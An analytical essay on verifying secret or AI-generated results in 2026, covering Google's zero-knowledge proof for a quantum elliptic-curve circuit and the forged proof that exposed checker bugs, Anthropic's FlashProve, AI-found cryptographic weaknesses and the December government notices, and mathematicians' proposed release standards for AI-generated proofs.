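The zero-knowledge proof covers a single addition of two points, and the full attack needs 28. Shor's algorithm uses two 256-bit numbers, and Google's version processes them 16 bits at a time, which gives 2 × 256 / 16 = 32 additions. A table lookup replaces the first one, and an ordinary computer can make up for the last three afterwards. Each remaining addition also needs about 3 × 2¹⁶ Toffoli gates to look up points in a table. For the circuit with fewer gates, the total is

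28 × (2,100,000 + 196,608) ≈ 64 million.

Google rounds this up to 70 million. The circuit with fewer qubits needs about 81 million, which Google rounds up to 90 million. The full attack also takes 16 more qubits than one addition.

The resources needed for one addition are easily mistaken for those needed to break the encryption. Bischoff makes this mistake, and so does Ivezic (2026) in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, although his article later gives correct totals for the whole attack. The mistake makes the gate count about 30 times too small.

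Readers have to check for themselves the step from one addition to 28, but it relies only on published methods that other researchers also use. Google's estimates for real machines are less certain. Babbush and Neven, in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, estimate that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take a few minutes. The paper assumes that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong and that the control system reacts in 10 microseconds. At 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. An attacker could do half this work before seeing the victim's public key, which leaves about 9 minutes, slightly less than the average time Bitcoin takes to record a payment. No such machine exists. According to Bischoff, the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits.

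### How much 9,024 tests can establish

Google didn't prove that its circuits are always correct, but the attack doesn't require them to be. If 1% of the points in a quantum computer's memory end up in the wrong place, Shor's algorithm fails at most 1% of the time. Even if each of the 28 additions misplaced 1% of the points, no more than about a quarter would be in the wrong place at the end. An attacker would occasionally have to rerun the algorithm.

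If a circuit is wrong on a share p of all inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 independent random tests is (1 − p)⁹⁰²⁴.

| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing every test | Average number of tries before it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 2¹³⁰ | more than 10³⁹ |
| 0.1% | about 0.00012 | about 8,300 |
| 0.01% | about 0.41 | 2 or 3 |

The last column matters because Google could have tried more than once. The test inputs depend on the circuit, so a prover can't build the answers to known tests into it, since any change to the circuit produces new tests. But this also gives a dishonest prover as many attempts as they like. They could add a gate and then another that undoes it, which changes the circuit's bytes, and therefore the tests, without changing its answers. They could also run the tests on their own computers and create the compute-intensive zero-knowledge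 proof only after a circuit had passed.

A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs could pass the tests this way without much trouble, but even a billion tries would probably not be enough for one that is wrong on more than about 0.23%, and one that is wrong on 1% would never pass. Babbush and colleagues claim only that their circuits are right on at least 99% of inputs. The tests are strong enough to support that claim if the random-number generator is as unpredictable as cryptographers believe.

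### The forged proof

On 17 April Trail of Bits published a zero-knowledge proof that Keegan Ryan, a researcher at the company, had forged. The proof was for a circuit that supposedly added points on secp256k1 using 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, which would have beaten Google's circuit on every measure. Google's verification software accepted the proof, and nobody could have told it apart from a genuine one.

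Ryan had exploited bugs in Google's checking program. To reduce the computation needed for the proof, Google had turned off some safety checks and assumed the secret circuit file was correctly formatted. A malformed file could make the program carry out a gate without counting it. The program also failed to reject gates that used the same qubit as both input and output, so Ryan's circuit could erase data in a way that no quantum circuit can. The circuit really used almost six million Toffoli gates. Google fixed the program and issued new proofs, and Trail of Bits says the bugs don't affect Google's scientific claims.

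The cryptography had worked. Ryan's proof correctly showed that Google's program had accepted his circuit, but acceptance didn't mean what everyone thought it did. A misformalized theorem in Lean has the same problem. Ryan writes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. In Google's case, readers have to trust the checking program, the compiler that translated it, SP1 and Groth16. Babbush and colleagues add that Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge their proof.

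Bugs in a checking program do more damage when the object it checks is secret. With the four-colour theorem, people who distrusted the original programs wrote new ones and ran them on the same configurations. Outsiders could write a new simulator, but only Google could run it on Google's secret circuits. Google deserves credit for publishing its simulator with clear instructions, because Ryan says he could not have found the bugs otherwise.

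### An open reconstruction

On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits of nearly the same size, along with their code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) builds its design from ideas in published papers, including one by Google.

Adding two points requires division modulo a prime, which was the step that used the most resources in earlier circuits. Programs usually divide this way using an extended version of Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors. A quantum circuit can't simply discard its intermediate results, so it needs many extra qubits to hold them. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs the basic Euclidean algorithm and records its decisions, such as whether to halve a number or swap two, in a compact string of bits. It then replays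 those decisions on a second pair of numbers to get the result. This saves qubits because the circuit doesn't have to hold all the numbers from both stages at once, and the replay also saves several multiplications.

Google had described this trick a few months earlier in a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm. Gidney writes that he and his colleagues knew anyone could uncover their secret by reading their previous papers and putting "two and two together". Trail of Bits had got part of the way in April. The zero-knowledge proof hid everything except the claim itself, but the claim included the number of qubits, and from that number Ryan worked out that Google must have avoided an older method that needs about 512 extra qubits.

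| Circuit | Qubits for one addition | Toffoli gates for one addition | Toffoli gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly 10% fewer gates. The best earlier design for reducing gates, which Daniel Litinski published in 2023, used about 200 million gates and around twice as many qubits as Google's circuits.

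The open circuits are good evidence that Google's figures were right, because readers can now study a design that nearly matches them. They don't prove that Google had its own circuits in March. The evidence for that is the repaired zero-knowledge proof and Gidney's confirmation that the key ideas are the same.

Schrottenloher's testing was less thorough than Google's in one way, because his simulation saves time by replacing standard parts such as adders with ordinary arithmetic instead of simulating every gate. He also concludes from 10,000 passed random tests that the circuits fail on at most about one input in 10,000. But a circuit with exactly that failure rate would pass all the tests about 37% of the time, so three in 10,000 is a safer upper limit. These weaknesses are less serious than they would be if the circuits were secret, since anyone can run more tests.

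Other researchers have since improved on both sets of circuits. In September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), the report of an open competition, described a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, reached 1.356 million gates with 1,419 qubits and found no errors in 100,000 tests. They caution that they and Google count some resources differently, so the comparison isn't exact. A November paper, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), cites a design by Initio Intelligence that needs 24.9 to 28.2 million gates for the whole attack, less than half of Google's total.

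### Was hiding the circuit a good idea?

Google had published its earlier attacks on encryption in full, and Babbush and colleagues explain why they withheld the details of this one. They worried that criminals or hostile states could use a detailed design once quantum computers were large enough. Keeping the whole result secret would also have been dangerous, because people who overestimate the cost of an attack may put off replacing vulnerable cryptography. Software companies often get a few months to fix a flaw before researchers publish it, but cryptocurrencies need much longer because their users have to agree on any change. Some coins may never be safe, since more than 1.7 million bitcoins use an old type of locking script that exposes the public key, and many of their owners have lost the private keys needed to move them.

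Google also had a reason to support its number with evidence. A cryptocurrency has value only while people trust it, and Babbush and Neven argue that an unsupported claim about breaking one can be a kind of attack. They discussed the release with the US government and urged other research groups to follow their example.

Gidney went along with the plan, partly because he had always wanted to publish a zero-knowledge proof, but he never expected the secret to last the year. He now says, "We should just publish openly," and gives three reasons.

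- Announcing a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks the publicity could easily have multiplied the number of people working on this problem by a hundred. At least one public contest to find better circuits was a direct result of the paper.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Gidney mentions the statistician George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems because he thought they were homework.
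- A zero-knowledge proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten. If quantum computers large enough to run the attack already existed, Gidney thinks it would be idiotic to announce that you alone knew how to make it much cheaper.

Aaronson's first instinct was closer to Google's position. He thought of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and didn't publish the answer. But the cryptographers he most respected told him that decades of experience favoured publishing.

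The outcome mostly supports Gidney, although the algorithm was unusually hard to keep secret because Google had already published the main idea. Bischoff writes that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but Schrottenloher's paper came out two months after Google's. Even two months was too short to protect anyone, because replacing the cryptography will take years.

The experiment was more successful as a way of checking a hidden algorithm. Google made an exact claim, outsiders found and reported a serious flaw in the evidence, and open work later supported the claim. It helped that the circuit was easy to test, since a computer can immediately check whether the circuit has added two points correctly.

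### Hidden Lean proofs

A theorem can't be tested on random inputs in this way, but a company could prove in zero knowledge that it has a Lean proof. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh published zkPi, a system that does this. Boneh also co-wrote Google's paper. zkPi expresses Lean's rules for checking a proof as equations, then proves in zero knowledge that a secret proof of a public formal statement satisfies them.

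In their tests, which allowed four and a half minutes per theorem, zkPi handled about 58% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14% of those in Mathlib. Most of these theorems have short proofs. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far larger than any proof in those tests.

Even with a much faster version, people would still have to read the formal statement, and they could no longer run the proof through several independent checkers. When Kumar published his false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, Lean's developers could examine it and repair the kernel. If he had published only a zero-knowledge proof that a buggy checker had accepted it, they would have known that something was wrong but not where to look, and with a less famous theorem they might not have noticed the error at all.

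### Proving which model wrote an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs can also support a claim about where a result came from. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular language model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't tell whether a company or a routing service has switched them to a different model.

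The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. For each reply, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof that a model with those weights generated the text, without revealing the weights. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the costs.

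| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving a reply | About 110 tokens a second on one high-end graphics processor |
| Extra computing | 72 to 94 times as much as running the model normally |
| Size of the proof | About 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking the proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

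FlashProve is a big improvement on the only previous proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. But Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it can't handle more than 1,024 tokens per request. A model working on a research problem usually writes far more than that, and each new token can depend on everything before it, so cutting the run into short pieces wouldn't be enough to prove it.

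FlashProve has better protection against the kind of bug that Ryan found. It comes with two programs for checking proofs, one built for speed and a slower one written in Lean. Anthropic has proved in Lean that the slower program accepts only the claims it should, and the two programs gave the same results on every test. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean files and the code that runs all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them. The program that creates the proofs has no formal verification. A bug there shouldn't allow false proofs to pass, but it could leak information about the weights.

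Companies can also use chips that report which software they are running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists this as one way to show that nobody has tampered with a model's code. Users then have to trust the chip's maker.

A FlashProve certificate for a mathematical proof wouldn't show whether the proof is correct, because the same weights can produce both correct and incorrect proofs. Nor would it show who had the idea. A researcher could write a proof, paste it into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, and FlashProve would correctly certify that the model had produced the text. A reader would need to see the prompt to rule this out. The certificate also wouldn't show how many other replies the company had discarded.

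## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

Google kept its quantum circuit secret but stated exactly what the circuit could do, which gave outsiders a specific claim to test. Anthropic and OpenAI gave them no comparable claim on 5 December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. Earlier that year, Anthropic had twice published attacks on cryptography in full, and those attacks show that a real weakness can be far from a usable attack.

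### HAWK and reduced-round AES

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient confirm who sent a message. HAWK's designers built it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition. The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The version Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version reduced to seven. Cryptographers often attack reduced versions to gauge the safety margin.

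| | HAWK | AES with 7 of its 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Work to recover a small key falls from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ | 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack |
| Time to find it | About 60 hours, including tests | About a week |
| Computing cost | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| Main check | Running the attack | Nearly a month of study by two researchers |
| Systems in use that it breaks | None | None |

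The HAWK figures are for a small key size that the designers provided as a target for attacks. If each step took a billionth of a second, 2⁶⁴ steps would take almost 600 years and 2³⁸ steps less than five minutes. Anthropic describes the attack as halving the effective key size, although for this key the exponent falls by only about 40%. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack.

The AES attack can't be run in practice because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choice with the same key. At a trillion texts a second, this would take more than a trillion years. The claimed speedup therefore compares two theoretical running times, and its size depends on how one measures them.

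Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June, and in July it coordinated its own announcement with the one on NIST's public mailing list. Nobody had to replace any software, because HAWK was still a candidate. Doubling the size of its keys would restore the intended strength but remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK, whose main attraction was its efficiency.

### Attacks that anyone can run

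An attack that recovers keys is easy to check. A skeptic can generate a key pair, hand over only the public key, and see whether the program returns the secret key. This takes no expertise and no trust in the developer. A theoretical speedup is an argument about how many steps an attack would take. An expert has to read either that argument or, if someone has written a formal proof, the formal statement it proves.

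Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the AES attack and write the paper. They were much quicker to trust a later attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices. It works on 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds and recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack needed about 2⁸⁶ steps. Anthropic was confident in the attack because its researchers could watch it succeed, although they had not yet worked out why some keys were harder to recover than others.

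An attack may work only on some keys, so the skeptic should test several keys chosen at random. A program that recovers 20 out of 20 random keys probably works on most keys, but the 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is only 86%.

Anthropic also released good evidence about who did the work. The HAWK project's supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on project management. In the AES project, Claude at first insisted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. Anthropic published its researcher's replies, typing errors included, and they contain encouragement but no cryptographic ideas. It also released Claude's written reasoning from the session that produced the main idea. But Anthropic didn't say how many other ciphers Claude had attacked without success, so readers can't work out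 a success rate.

### The lattice papers

AI and security researchers spent days in late November speculating about a "bombshell" in encryption, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic published a set of papers on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in regular grids with many dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices whose extra structure makes them efficient. Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

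Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Against the standards as people use them, the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

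An attack can be an advance and still be slower than the old one on every key in use. Suppose the old attack on a key of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)⁴) steps. For n = 256, log₂ n is 8, so the new attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the old one takes 2²⁵⁶. The two are equally fast at n = 65,536, and the new attack is faster beyond that. Anthropic claimed an advance of this type, which would mean that if somebody scaled up the standards, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

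Publication therefore corrected the rumours quickly. The papers were about lattices, so they gave no reason to think that anyone had broken RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two older systems that protect most internet connections. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits, who had forged the proof about Google's circuit, explained the next day that the algorithms did not break lattice cryptography either (Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). But the panel expects others to improve the attack soon, and can't yet say whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

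### What the December notices say

Two days later, US agencies warned of a different discovery. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that the warning referred to their findings and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. The table shows what the public learned.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each company, separately |
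| When? | "In recent months", with the exact dates withheld |
| Where are they? | In the mathematics of some widely used cryptography |
| Which algorithms? | Not stated, except that the post-quantum standards are safe |
| How does an attack work? | Withheld |
| Does it need a quantum computer? | Not stated |
| What would it cost? | Not stated |

The notices differ on how urgent the problem is. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.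 The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

The two notices can both be true. An attack that only a rich government could afford, and only against a few targets, would threaten classified networks without being widespread. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so a future attack could expose secrets that people send today. Anthropic and OpenAI said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a government or a bank.

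Other official statements added little. British officials confirmed that the discovery existed and saw no immediate threat. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who recommended a "measured approach" for most users. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, in a short statement on 3 December, expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards after reviewing the research that Anthropic reported, apparently the lattice papers. The statement does not seem to discuss the secret findings.

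Because the agencies gave no details, readers could easily confuse the two discoveries. Otto's article of 2 December presented the NSA's warning as following from the lattice papers, and the companies took three days to correct this.

### Reading the guidance for clues

Outsiders soon tried to work out which system was weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, studied the technical guidance that the NSA issued with its warning. The guidance tells operators to look for algorithms missing from the NSA's approved lists. Its examples include all except the largest elliptic curves, but not RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the notices mentioned no progress in building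 quantum ones.

The list of unapproved algorithms is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would have included the 256-bit curve P-256 even if nobody had discovered anything. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) describes how the NSA had already dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms in 2015. The change in the NSA's advice is stronger evidence. The agency had long opposed hybrid methods, which combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum algorithm, but it now allowed one that was already widely available. Valsorda reasonably takes this as a sign of haste, though it doesn't show which system is weak.

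People with better information made conflicting public statements. Soghoian reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the problem was "a big deal". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects posts in which Prince told readers to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Wang, citing the *Financial Times*, says RSA is not affected. Prince may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing the finding.

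"Broken" is also vague. Cryptographers may call a system broken when any attack beats its intended strength, even if nobody could carry out the attack. The best general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If somebody reduced this to 2¹¹⁰, a million machines each doing a trillion steps a second would still need about 41 million years. If the new figure were 2⁸⁰, the same machines would finish in two weeks. Either discovery would fit the public description of a weakness in the underlying mathematics.

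### How much the indirect evidence shows

Indirect evidence can show how serious the finding is only if we would expect different evidence from a minor finding. A reduction to 2¹¹⁰ steps is a useful example of a minor finding to compare against, because it would be real and new but harmless for now.

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which makes a simple mistake less likely. If both had found the same attack, each could have checked the other's work, but their statement is equally consistent with two unrelated and fairly minor results. Even a match would be little evidence that the attack was a major one, since models trained on the same literature might well find the same small improvement first.

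Government review is better evidence that the weaknesses exist. The NSA says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, and it could judge an attack that outsiders can't see. However, the agencies reached their assessment "in consultation with" the companies, and didn't say that anyone had run the attack or checked a proof. They also already wanted a faster transition, so even a modest discovery would have given them a reason to repeat the advice. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and new national security purchases had to be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027.

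Wang suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness since at least 2015. He notes that the NSA dropped P-256 that year and told suppliers who had not yet switched to elliptic curves not to spend much on switching. If he is right, the NSA had years to study the attack, and its warning deserves more weight. But the NSA said at the time that it was worried about quantum computers, and nothing public contradicts that explanation.

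According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed both security clearances for future work and a "first look" at findings. Officials would be less likely to take these steps over a harmless speedup, but they might still do so if they feared the next discovery more than this one.

Early migration is the most informative evidence, because it costs money and can cause outages. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, a security newsletter, lists other changes:

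- Cloudflare moved its target for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027.
- Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that let browsers confirm a website's identity, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February 2027.
- Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027.

The companies could hardly urge everyone else to hurry and then keep their own old schedules, so we would expect some of these changes even after a small discovery. Moving early is also worthwhile regardless of the discovery, because post-quantum cryptography protects against quantum computers. The changes are not independent of each other either, since Cloudflare had been briefed and others may simply have followed the NSA's advice.

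Chrome's deadline is harder to explain as a push for post-quantum cryptography, because it singles out P-256 and gives website operators little more than three months. If that were Google's only aim, it would have little reason to treat P-256 differently from RSA. The deadline is therefore the best public evidence that the finding concerns 256-bit curves and that somebody well informed takes it seriously. We can't infer from it whether an attack would take 2⁸⁰ steps or 2¹¹⁰, since a cautious company might retire a curve at the first sign of trouble.

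Experts who spoke to Geller for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still recommended moving quickly. This seems the right reading of the notices, because outsiders have good reason to believe that the companies found something but much less reason to believe any particular account of what it can do.

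### A challenge test

If the companies have an attack they can run, they could demonstrate it in a challenge test, as Tartaglia did with his method for cubic equations. Here is a toy version. Find a number x such that 5ˣ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The remainders of the first six powers of 5 are 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, so x = 6. A reader can check the answer in one line:

5⁶ = 15,625 = 679 × 23 + 8.

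This is called a discrete logarithm problem. Some older cryptography replaces 23 with a prime of more than 900 digits, which leaves too many powers to search. Checking an answer is still easy because a computer can reach a very high power by repeated squaring. In the toy problem, 5² leaves a remainder of 2, so 5⁴ leaves 2² = 4, and 5⁶ leaves 4 × 2 = 8. Finding the private key for an elliptic curve is a similar problem that uses repeated addition of points instead of repeated multiplication.

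The company must not choose the target, because it could pick x = 6 first, calculate 8, and then pretend to have worked backwards. An outside examiner who made the target this way would also know the answer and could leak it. The target should come from public randomness that nobody can predict, such as a future lottery draw, through a rule agreed beforehand. For the toy problem, we could divide the number drawn by 22 and add 1 to the remainder. A draw of 95 leaves 7, so the target is 8. Every target from 1 to 22 has an answer, because the powers of 5 produce all of these remainders when divided by 23. The rule also has to say which draw counts, or the company could wait for one that suits it.

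This is harder to arrange for RSA. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and whoever multiplies them knows what they are. Several organizations would have to generate the number together, using a method that lets none of them learn the primes.

A challenge test can't confirm an attack that needs too much computation to run, such as the one on seven-round AES, or one that needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. A smaller target can help in some cases. On a 160-bit elliptic curve, known general methods take about 2⁸⁰ steps, so a company that solved a random target in an afternoon on one computer would clearly have something new. Outsiders would then have to estimate how much more computation the method would need at 256 bits, which they can't do reliably without knowing how it works. The examiners would also need to limit computing power, since a company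 with huge data centres might solve a small target by brute force.

The test may also show attackers where to look, which is the secret that matters most to them. If a company solved a target on a 256-bit curve, everyone would know that such curves were weak. The company could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had solved at least one of several targets without revealing which. Attackers would still learn that one system on a short list had a practical weakness.

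Bitcoin is a poor challenge test for a claimed break of its 256-bit curve. Anyone who could break the curve with little computation could take coins from old wallets whose public keys are visible, but this would be theft and would prove very little, because a thief who had recovered the private keys would produce signatures as valid as the owner's. Tsai quotes a report that four wallets, inactive since Bitcoin's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins within hours of the government's warning. The coins went to newer and safer types of address, so the owners were probably protecting them, but outsiders could not rule out theft from the signatures.

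### The case for secrecy and the case against

The case for withholding the method is strong. Operators cannot patch a mathematical weakness, so they have to replace the affected algorithm everywhere, and the NSA warns that this may be difficult or impossible in some devices without new hardware. If the companies published an attack now, criminals and hostile governments could use it long before most operators had finished replacing the algorithm. They could also use it on messages they had already recorded, which no later upgrade can protect.

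Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Hiding the algorithm's name supports these measures, because other researchers who knew it could use their own models to look for weaknesses in that algorithm. Google's experience with its quantum circuit suggests that even a vague announcement attracts competitors.

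The secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the weakness. Wang guesses that a Chinese model will find it within months or a year. He has no hard evidence for this timing, but the companies point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing such research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Wang is roughly right, Anthropic and OpenAI may finish their own migration in time, but federal agencies aiming for 2030 will not.

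Secrecy also makes it harder to decide what to replace first. Where post-quantum signatures aren't available yet, Valsorda would accept 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary alternative to a 256-bit curve. Prince advised assuming that RSA is affected too. An operator who can't upgrade everything at once needs to know whether RSA is affected, but doesn't need the details of the attack.

Soghoian worries that people will panic and rush. He compares the situation to the Y2K upgrades, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that hurried changes can take important systems down. He also objects to the NSA's role, because the agency has supplied most of the useful technical information even though it benefits from weak encryption when it spies on other countries and many cryptographers distrust it. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details have had to promise not to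 discuss them.

A company can get outside scrutiny before it publishes everything. The review panel had two weeks with the lattice papers before anyone else could read them, and in its verdict it told the public which systems the attack concerned, what kind of computer it needed and roughly how impractical it was. No outside group has published a similar verdict on the December findings. The companies have good reasons to hide the method, and perhaps to withhold the algorithm's name for a short time. They have given no specific reason for refusing to say whether an attack needs a quantum computer or roughly how much computation it would take, although those answers would also help attackers somewhat.

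## Proposed standards and the reasons labs withhold

AI companies have so far decided for themselves what to publish with each result. Mathematicians want common rules, and the most detailed proposal comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood. The group grew out of a protest statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by 22 September 2026, according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026). OpenAI responded to the statement by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. Those mathematicians set up an independent group instead and invited others to join.

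On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. For its first task, the advisory group (AGMAI) asked mathematicians what should happen to these results. It received over 600 replies and published its advice to all AI labs on 29 September. The group says "a clear plurality" of respondents supported the advice, but a plurality can be less than half, and people who answer such a survey may not be typical of mathematicians.

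### The September recommendations

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* first asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest of its advice is for labs that continue. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. The remaining recommendations cover proofs that nobody understands yet.

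To give earlier authors credit, the lab should search the literature for ideas related to those in the proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the ideas independently. Wood had complained that OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture failed to credit very similar ideas.

AGMAI also considers it the lab's job to have a model rewrite each proof as an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements, because language models make this easy. Rewriting helps readers understand the proof, but it hides the model's original output, which is evidence about the model. The group therefore encourages labs to release that output too.

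Papers should go into a repository that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of later changes. Readers can then cite a fixed version and see what a lab claimed on a given date. Others have had similar ideas. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a new site where mathematicians could examine, correct and attribute AI-generated proofs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, calls for connected and curated repositories.

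For each result, the lab should name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also explain how the model came to work on that problem. A lab that releases many results together should say how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve. Giving only the total number of failures doesn't meet this standard, because the unsolved problems may have been much harder than the solved ones.

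Labs should formalize proofs as far as possible and supply the challenge file that Comparator needs. If full formalization would take too long, they should say how much they have formalized. For example, a lab might have a Lean proof that is complete except for some standard results.

Finally, labs should pay for the work of understanding their results, but existing nonprofit institutions, rather than the labs or AGMAI, should choose which efforts to support. A company that chose for itself might favour the theorems that make it look best. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, adds that the group wants fair access to the models, to keep science from splitting into richer and poorer tiers.

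### How far OpenAI complied

OpenAI released its 372 groups of results a week later. OpenAI said that it had drawn on the group's recommendations.

| Recommendation | What it mainly helps with | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing problems on closed models | Fairness to other researchers | Refused |
| Cite earlier ideas | Credit and novelty | Patchy, with improvements promised |
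| Write readable proofs | Understanding | Often poor, with improvements promised |
| Use an independent repository | Credit | No, but OpenAI kept a public history of changes |
| Name the model | Claims about the model | No, only "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish prompts and reasoning summaries | The AI's share of the work | For 10 results |
| Give time and cost | Claims about the model | Estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
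| Formalize proofs | Truth | Main results of 300 manuscripts, out of 722 released and 719 left after three withdrawals |
| Report failures and the choice of problems | Claims about the model | A total of about 4,000 problems, without a list |
| Let nonprofits distribute funding | Understanding | Funding promised, but no word on who would distribute it |

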